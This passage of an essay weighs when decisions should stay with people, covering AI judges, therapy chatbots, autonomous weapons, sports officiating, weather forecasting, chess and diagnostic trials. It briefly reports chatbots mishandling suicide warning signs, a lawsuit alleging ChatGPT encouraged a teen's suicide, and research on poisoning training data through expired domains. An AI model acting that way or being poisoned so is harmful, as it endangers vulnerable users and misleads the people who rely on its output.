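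Good Judgment also wrote that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, but the 2026 results no longer fit that description. Metaculus's tournaments also avoid Good Judgment's objection about old forecasts, since the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same months. But the questions resolved within months, so the scores don't measure how well either group would forecast events several years away.

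Neither human forecasters nor Claude expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one in about 2035. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

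## Which decisions are reserved for people on moral or legal grounds?

A forecasting tournament can show who gives better answers, but it can't settle who ought to be giving them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not act as judges or psychotherapists, even if they could do the work. He came to this view partly because of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a therapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. Some of his colleagues saw it as the start of cheap automated therapy for everyone, and the astronomer Carl Sagan liked the idea too, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*

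Weizenbaum thought that some work consists largely of respect, understanding and love between people, and that it is degrading to offer someone a program instead. He also thought that judging people takes shared experience. An American judge, however clever and fair, could not sit in a Japanese family court because he has not lived the kind of life the family is quarrelling about, and a computer would be even more foreign to them. Finally, he worried about responsibility, because nobody understood the largest programs any more after so many programmers had patched them, and an official who acted on the output could say that the computer had decided.

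The family court example is close to a performance claim. If the objection to the American judge is that he would misread the family and rule badly, a program that ruled well would answer it. But Weizenbaum's points about respect and responsibility don't depend on a program making mistakes, so good rulings would not answer them.

Weizenbaum's wording was inconsistent. He wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" because nobody knew how to make computers wise, an objection that would lapse if someone found out how. But in a passage that Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes, he held that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines became. This second objection is about who should have the authority to decide. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his book,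 it rests on a distinction between deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment.

John McCarthy once asked Weizenbaum what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing", and Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. McCarthy was asking about knowledge, which a program might acquire, while Weizenbaum was defending a relationship between the judge and the person judged. Buchanan (1976), one of MYCIN's builders, was more receptive to Weizenbaum's book. He wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* that even readers who weren't alarmed by the book could benefit from its challenge "to sharpen our moral criteria".

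### Therapy from a chatbot

CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a test of whether a program can do some of a therapist's work. Researchers at Dartmouth College built the program, a chatbot called Therabot, on a large language model. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned half to use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list.

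After four weeks, the depressed people who used Therabot had improved by 6.1 points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Across the three conditions, the researchers estimated that the gap between the groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as a medium to large effect. Users also reported that they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

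The trial assigned no one to a human therapist, so it can't show that Therabot does as well as one. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people who know that help is coming later may put off trying to get better. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial didn't test Therabot without supervision. But users could talk to Therabot at any hour, an advantage few therapists could match. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* notes that Therabot's developers thought this might partly explain its success.

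Other chatbots have responded badly in a crisis. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues sent language models and commercial therapy bots messages that a therapist ought to recognise as warning signs. Some answered a question that hinted at suicide as if it were an ordinary request for information. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Such failures of performance are a strong reason not to rely on these programs now, but a later program might avoid them.

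Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned therapy by AI. Its law lets therapists use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The law reserves that work for people and makes no exception for a program that proves as good as a therapist.

Some experiments bear more directly on Weizenbaum's point about respect, because they vary only who the reader thinks is writing. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine of them with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive than the others did. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. In an earlier experiment, Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard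 when a reply was labelled as AI.

Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But the replies addressed other people's troubles, so the raters weren't receiving sympathy themselves.

Suppose a woman takes comfort from a kind message and then learns that a program wrote it. If she is disappointed, it is because she valued the thought that someone understood her and cared, not because of the wording. A program could give her that thought only by deceiving her. This is a good reason to label AI replies and keep human therapists available, but a poor reason to stop someone else from using a chatbot if he prefers one or if his real alternative is a waiting list, as it was in the trial.

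### An appeal that judges had already decided

In 2023 the US Chief Justice, John Roberts, predicted that "human judges will be around for a while". Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested whether a language model could do a judge's work. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in a study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Posner and Saran first reported the experiment in January 2025.

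The appeal came from a real war crimes case. A Yugoslav general had supported Bosnian Serb forces who attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether he was guilty only if he had directed his support specifically at their crimes. Spamann and Klöhn gave half of the judges a precedent that required such direction, which pointed to overturning the conviction, and gave the other half one that did not. They also described the defendant as either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later conduct had no bearing on the legal question.

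The judges gave precedent little weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. Law students in a follow-up experiment stuck more closely to precedent, and so did GPT-4o, which ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, even telling it to consider sympathy, but it dismissed the defendant's character as legally irrelevant.

The sympathetic defendant differed from the other in nationality as well as in remorse, so we can't determine from the experiment how much of the judges' leniency was a response to his regret and how much to his being a Croat. It is therefore uncertain whether the judges were showing mercy.

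A second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case. A woman is severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and the court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The case uses Kansas law as it stood in 2018, which capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. (The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019.) Suppose the crash happened in Kansas but both friends lived in Nebraska. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, so she gets $250,000. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* treats Nebraska as that state because both friends lived there, so she gets the full $750,000.

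The researchers gave GPT-5 eight versions of the case, 25 times each, and it reached the legally correct result all 200 times. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case earlier did so 52% of the time. This time the judges showed no clear sympathy for either party. They seem to have disliked the cap, since the law called for it in 46% of their cases but only 31% of them applied it. They strayed further from the law under South Dakota's looser standard than under Wyoming's rule.

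These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also point out that South Dakota's standard may allow more than one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Not every model matched GPT-5's perfect record. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it followed South Dakota's standard every time and Wyoming's rule never, apparently applying the law of the friends' home state regardless of its instructions.

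Even so, the claim that a machine could not apply the law to a full case file as faithfully as a judge has failed in this setting. Whether a more faithful judge is a better one is another matter. Legal realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule when following it would be unjust. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, present such departures as perhaps an essential part of judging. (Claude drafted that summary of their work. Where it suggested using AI in cases that call for strict application of the rules, they added that they doubted there were many.)

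### Why keep a judge who follows the law less closely?

A judge's power comes from an appointment or an election, and citizens have some say in both. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would accept the rulings of a machine that they could not influence in this way. But a legislature could choose and replace the machine, and could test it on thousands of cases beforehand, which no appointments committee can do with a lawyer. The more serious difficulty is that one company's design choice could tilt every ruling in the country. Human judges differ in their experience and moral commitments, so no single outlook decides every case.

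People who lose a case are also owed reasons. A language model can write a competent opinion, but nobody can be sure that the reasons in it produced the ruling, which is also true of a judge's opinion. In the car accident experiment, few opinions mentioned how much the cap would cost the injured woman, although it seems to have influenced many of the rulings. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that we should judge an AI's opinions as we judge a human judge's, by whether they persuade us and not by how it arrived at them. This is a good answer to someone who wants sound arguments, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know that another person has heard her out, which is Weizenbaum's point about respect.

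Appeals matter because judges make mistakes. If the same model heard the case and the appeal, it might repeat its error. It might also be manipulated in ways the appeal would not reveal. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* described research in which as little as $60 spent on expired web domains could plant a false fact in a model's training data. But these problems don't require a human judge at the first hearing, because a person could hear the appeals.

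The argument from accountability is that somebody must answer for a wrong decision, and a machine can't be punished or shamed. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had used AI to draft, and both had to explain themselves to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It is hard to imagine a program doing the equivalent, but its developer or the court that used it could answer for it, as companies do for their products. American judges are generally immune from being sued over their rulings, so their accountability is limited too.

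Some critics reject a general right to a human decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people would be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, since a person's involvement doesn't guarantee accuracy or fairness. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat suggests more narrowly that courts try AI judges in minor cases if all parties consent. He writes that he would gladly have put his own traffic ticket before one in exchange for an immediate ruling. Consent in such a case removes much of the objection that an AI judge lacks legitimacy, but it removes less when a defendant agrees only because the alternative is months in jail awaiting a human judge.

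### What the rules require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example is a loan refusal by a bank's website without anyone looking at the application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person affected can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

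In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions just by having a clerk pass the score on.

Article 22 applies whether or not the person who steps in decides better than the program. The American payment rules that require a physician to do the final reading of a scan are similar in that respect. In 2025 the UK Parliament replaced its inherited version of Article 22 with a looser rule that allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

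Courts mostly reserve rulings for human judges. In July 2025, interim guidance for the US federal courts cautioned judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name. For other tasks, AI is already common. More than 60% of judges in one survey had used it in their work, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Althouse (2026), who reasonably wonders what counted as use. One federal judge in Texas uses it to prepare chronologies that would take his clerks up to an hour.

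It is harder to reserve a decision for a judge when a model helps write the opinion. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim et al., 2026) examines an arrangement in which the model helps with the writing while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. A judge is still deciding if they read the draft closely and could have reached another result, but not if they sign whatever the model produces, though the law would treat both rulings alike.

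### Weapons and the use of force

No treaty specifically reserves the decision to kill for people. In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to consider negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. At least 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, but the convention's members decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented formal negotiations. On 21 November the states gave a group of experts until 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

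Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs such weapons. The United States wanted voluntary guidelines and, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), proposed five more years of talks. Diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, said it regretted the outcome (ICRC, 2026).

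Supporters of a treaty make both performance and authority claims. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes an August appeal in which the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that advanced military technology was increasing the risk to civilians. A more accurate weapon might reduce that risk, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines without fear or anger could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. But the two leaders also called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral red line". Arkin's argument doesn't answer this objection, which would apply even if the machine never hit the wrong person.

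Pope Leo XIV supported the appeal. On 30 October 2026 he told a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He worried that a person on a target list or in a border control database would become "a mere data point". He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because victims might then have to confront "a faceless entity" instead of a responsible human being.

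These are Weizenbaum's concerns about respect and responsibility, applied to soldiers and border guards. But the Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which is a weaker demand than a ban on delegating them. An officer with time to examine and reject a machine's proposed target satisfies the demand for oversight, even though the machine has done much of the deciding. Negotiators in Geneva have to settle whether a treaty would require oversight or ban delegation.

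### Line judges and umpires

In sport, people have defended human judgment on principle for decades and then given it up. Baseball's officials long treated umpires' mistakes as part of the game's "human element". In 2010 the umpire Jim Joyce wrongly called a runner safe and deprived the pitcher Armando Galarraga of a perfect game, one in which no opposing batter reaches base. Joyce admitted the mistake that night, but the league let the call stand. Four years later it greatly expanded the use of video replay.

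In 2007, Wimbledon began letting players challenge line calls, using cameras that track the ball. In 2025, after 147 years of using line judges, it replaced them all with an electronic system. Some players and spectators missed the judges, but few people argued that a player should lose a point because a person had misjudged where the ball landed.

The new system had an embarrassing failure that July, in a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. A shot by Kartal landed out, but the system made no call because an operator had mistakenly switched off part of it. Pavlyuchenkova should have won the game on that point, but the umpire had it replayed. She lost the game but went on to win the match. The organisers changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking by mistake, but did not bring back the line judges.

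Major League Baseball kept its umpires but, from the 2026 season, let the batter, pitcher or catcher appeal a called ball or strike to a tracking system that can overturn the call. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails. On the opening weekend, players made 175 challenges and 54% succeeded, according to TSN's *MLB reveals 54 per cent overturn rate after opening weekend* (2026). The rate was almost the same by mid-June (Baseball Reference, *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, 2026).

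| Who challenged | Challenges | Calls overturned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 1,363 | 59.4% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 978 | 47.4% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 32 | 34.8% |
| All | 4,452 | 2,373 | 53.3% |

Players challenge only calls they think are mistaken, and because they have so few challenges, they save them for the calls they feel sure about. The table therefore doesn't show that umpires get half their calls wrong. The results also depend on how well the players judge pitches. Catchers, who have the best view of the pitch, were right more often than batters, and batters were right more often than the few pitchers who tried.

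The league also had to define a strike exactly. The traditional zone depends partly on how a batter stands when he prepares to swing, which leaves the umpire some room for judgment. For challenges, the top of the zone is 53.5% of the player's height and the bottom is 27%, measured above the middle of home plate, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Challenges*. For a six-foot batter, the zone runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Under this definition, the machine's calls can be wrong only because of measurement error.

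A legislature could do something similar with the car accident case by replacing South Dakota's standard with Wyoming's rule. The change would make the correct answer easier to determine, but would also remove the discretion some judges used to avoid the cap. Baseball lost little by defining the strike zone precisely, because few people want umpires to show mercy to pitchers. But many people want judges to be able to show mercy to defendants, and they may accept less consistent rulings to keep that.

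## How long does a person add value beside a stronger machine?

Baseball kept its umpires even though cameras can locate a pitch more precisely. In other fields, people often defend keeping a person involved by saying that a person and a machine will do better together than the machine would alone. This can be true even after the machine becomes the better judge, because the person can still correct some of its mistakes. How long it stays true depends largely on how far behind the person falls and how often the two make the same mistakes.

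### When a weaker judge still helps

Suppose a forecaster and a computer program each predict tomorrow's high temperature, and a newspaper prints a weighted average of the two. Neither is biased, so over many days each one's errors average out to zero. The forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of h degrees, and the program's have a smaller one, m. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together. If the forecaster gets a weight of w and the program gets 1 − w, the variance of the printed forecast's error (its standard deviation squared) is:

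w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

If the newspaper ignores the forecaster, w is 0 and the variance is m². Raising w slightly above 0 changes the variance at a rate of 2m(rh − m), which is a reduction only if rh is smaller than m. The forecaster therefore deserves some weight only if r is below m/h. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

If h = 2, r = 0.2 and m = 1, the forecaster's best weight is 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14. If the program predicts 20 degrees and the forecaster predicts 24, the newspaper should print about 20.6. Over many days, this weighting makes the error variance about 9% lower than the program's. If engineers improve the program until m = 0.4, the best weight falls to zero, so the forecaster adds nothing even though she is as accurate as before.

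| Program's error spread (m) | Forecaster's best weight | Change in error variance at that weight | Change if she gets equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | −40% | −40% |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | −9% | +45% |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | −1% | +236% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | +600% |

The last column shows what happens if the forecaster and the program get equal weight. Their combined forecast becomes worse than the program's own long before she has nothing useful to add. At m = 1, she improves on the program only if her weight stays below about 0.29.

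The correlation also determines how long she remains useful after the program overtakes her. With r = 0.2, she can help until the program's error spread is a fifth of hers, but with r = 0.5, only until it is half of hers. If the program's error spread halved every five years, she would remain useful for nearly twelve years after being overtaken with r = 0.2, and for five years with r = 0.5.

Human and machine errors are usually related. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions, just as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment judged the same image as the software.

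The formula gives the forecaster the same weight every day, but she can do better if she knows when to step in. She might accept the program's forecast on most days and overrule it only when she learns of something like Meehl's broken leg. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) therefore includes two separate factors in its theory of teams: how correlated the errors are, and how well people can tell when they are right.

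### Freestyle chess

The best-known claim about human-computer partnership comes from Garry Kasparov. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they tied 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match showed that a computer could help the weaker player catch up, but it didn't test whether either man and his computer played better together than the computer would have alone.

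A 2005 "freestyle" tournament came closer to testing that, because anyone could enter, with any combination of people and machines. By Kasparov's account, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to examine the right positions deeply, and concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was better than a strong computer alone. A speaker interviewed by Communications of the ACM was sure that this "law" held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation", but chess tournaments are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

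Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined many more games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 with almost as many by chess engines (programs that play chess) competing alone in the same years. To judge the moves he used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, and three measures of quality:

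- how often a player chose the move that Stockfish preferred
- how much worse than Stockfish's choice the player's moves were on average
- the same average error, scaled to allow for the larger errors that players make when one side is well ahead.

On the first measure, the freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places. On the other two, they took slightly fewer than half. A player can match Stockfish on most moves and still make a few costly errors, so the first measure alone doesn't establish that they played better. However, the engines' lowest error rates came from a series of matches that allowed more thinking time than the freestyle tournaments did. The figures are compatible with a real human contribution in those years, but not with the overwhelming advantage that Kasparov described.

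In centaur chess, where a person plays with the help of engines, the person often contributed by deciding which engine to believe when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Engines later became so strong that this stopped being worthwhile. Researchers have since combined up to ten AI systems with different strategies, starting with AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone. A program chose among the systems, so a person is no longer needed even where combining engines still helps.

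### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about a move, and their world federation lets them use engines. If people could still improve on an engine, one would expect them to do it here. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 world championships, and the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the 33rd.

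| Championship | Started | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

All ten wins in the 33rd championship followed the sudden death of a player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. The next final started with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play.

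Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game, a published book recommended a line that won a pawn, and the engines of the time also rated it highly. Edwards saw that his opponent could then draw by blocking the dark squares, and he found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. By the time of his championship, engines that evaluate positions with neural networks had made such wins very rare, and one of his few wins came from a clerical error. In another game of that final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, long enough for the rules to make the game a draw. He tried something else,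 but the game still ended in a draw.

The draws are only indirect evidence about what people contribute. Both players have engines, so if each of them improved an engine's play by the same amount, the game could still be drawn. Chess may also be a draw whenever neither side makes a serious mistake, and if so, better play from any source produces more draws. A direct test would enter some engines without human partners and see whether they finished lower, but these results include no such entrants. The results do show that differences in human skill, which decided most games in 1950, now decide very few.

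### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasting has a longer record, and the comparison is clearer because forecasters and programs predict the same weather. Official forecasts already combine human and machine work, since forecasters study the output of computer models before issuing a forecast.

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined two decades of forecasts from a US government centre. They scored next-day forecasts of at least an inch of rain by dividing the area where such rain was both predicted and observed by the total area where it was predicted, observed or both. The centre's forecasters scored 20–40% better than two American models and 5–15% better than the stronger European model.

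The main American global model improved from a score of 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. The forecasters kept their lead because they were working from better models too. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' latest score. A similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years.

But the forecasters couldn't beat a program that blended many models and corrected their systematic errors. In 2012 the two did about equally well, even on extreme rain. Much of the forecasters' work, especially for days further ahead, was deciding how much weight to give each model, and a program could do this too. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, notes that plain averages of statistical forecasts based on two or more models had already done particularly well against people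 in forecasting contests.

Forecasters still added value when they had reason to make a large change to a standard statistical forecast. When they moved the predicted high for the day by 8°F or more, their forecast was generally much more accurate. The bail judges who overruled an algorithm mostly made things worse, but unlike forecasters, who find out within days, they seldom learned whether they had been right.

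*Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) compared the National Weather Service's official forecasts with statistical ones at 79 American weather stations. Over four decades both became more accurate, and the official two-day forecast became as good as the one-day forecast had been 10 to 20 years earlier. But between 2012 and 2014, statistical forecasts based on the European model were nearly as accurate as the official ones for daily highs, and more accurate for overnight lows, humidity and the chance of rain. The Service was not yet using these statistical forecasts routinely, so its forecasters might have done better with them.

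By 2026 the forecasters had access to a stronger model but still did worse than it. Google DeepMind's hurricane model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. The forecasters' lead over the American rain model had also equaled roughly a decade of progress. The comparison shows how a single new model could erase a lead that had held steady for years, although rain and hurricanes are different problems.

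Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives the results up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about level on storm strength, for which the best forecasts came from a program that combines several models and corrects their biases. According to Local 10, DeepMind's model had already beaten the official forecasts at most time ranges in 2025, although the National Weather Service, asked about that season, replied that its official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any single model.

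Part of the gap is deliberate, because the forecasters give up some accuracy for consistency. A model's forecast can swing from one side to the other every six hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need something steadier. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predicted track jumped around while the official one moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure this consistency. Forecasters may not be needed to provide it for long, though, since engineers could presumably write a program that smooths a model's forecasts from one run to the next.

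### Doctors with language models

Doctors began using language models much more recently, and researchers have run randomised trials of how well the two work together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the doctors' reasoning and their diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

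The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. This may account for some of the gap. The doctors may also have tended to dismiss suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, which could account for some of it too. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) notes that the trial didn't test either explanation.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 70 doctors to see whether a better process would help. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. This time the doctors clearly benefited, scoring 85% if they saw the program's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional sources.

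The researchers had told the program to form its opinion independently, but they saw signs that the doctor's answer influenced it when the doctor went first. Under the formula, this would make the doctor's and the program's errors more correlated, so each would have less to gain from the other.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on kidney disease in a mostly French trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They asked 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, for their three most likely diagnoses in complex written cases.

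| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

(Everett and colleagues give both 87% and 90% for the program alone, and its lead over the assisted doctors was small enough to be chance.)

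The teams in the kidney trial lost accuracy because doctors rejected about half of the GPT-5 suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these after seeing its suggestion and left 93 wrong. They were good at keeping their own correct answers, as only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a mistaken suggestion.

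Other trials show that results vary with the task and the preparation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for those without one. In a rheumatology trial reported by RheumNow, a language model certified in Europe made doctors faster but no more accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten such studies and found some improvement over doctors alone, but so much variation that a new trial could plausibly show a large gain or a large loss.

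Tests based on written cases overstate the programs' ability, as they did MYCIN's, because a clinician has already picked out the relevant facts. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a harder test that used the actual records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. An OpenAI model diagnosed the patients more accurately than two experienced doctors who had the same information. Somebody still had to question and examine those patients to create the records, so a doctor can be essential to a diagnosis even if she adds nothing by reviewing the program's answer.

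### When teams gain

These cases could be unrepresentative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever side scores higher in an experiment has often had some luck. Still, a manager who wanted only the best results would usually have done better to use only the people or only the AI.

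The average combines very different results. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an explanation based on an experiment that gave people the same kind of help with two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
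| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have judged 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews correctly. Both teams therefore had room to beat the AI. But the people had the final say, so they had to know when to trust themselves. They apparently did with the birds, but their own judgements of the reviews were barely better than chance. People who are that bad at a task are probably also bad at recognising which of their answers are right.

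There was some reason to hope the losses would fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss. Teams showed losses when choosing between fixed options but seemed to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could have been chance. Language models are mostly used for creating things.

The same researchers have now repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on far fewer results, because only 171 included the AI working alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents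 also did the searching and reading, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Even so, the two reviews share almost no papers, and both found that AI helps people more reliably than people help AI.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In the first review, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to establish anything. In the second, dividing the work was associated with better results compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. One reason to expect it is that a person who takes only the parts she does better doesn't have to decide case by case whether to trust the machine.

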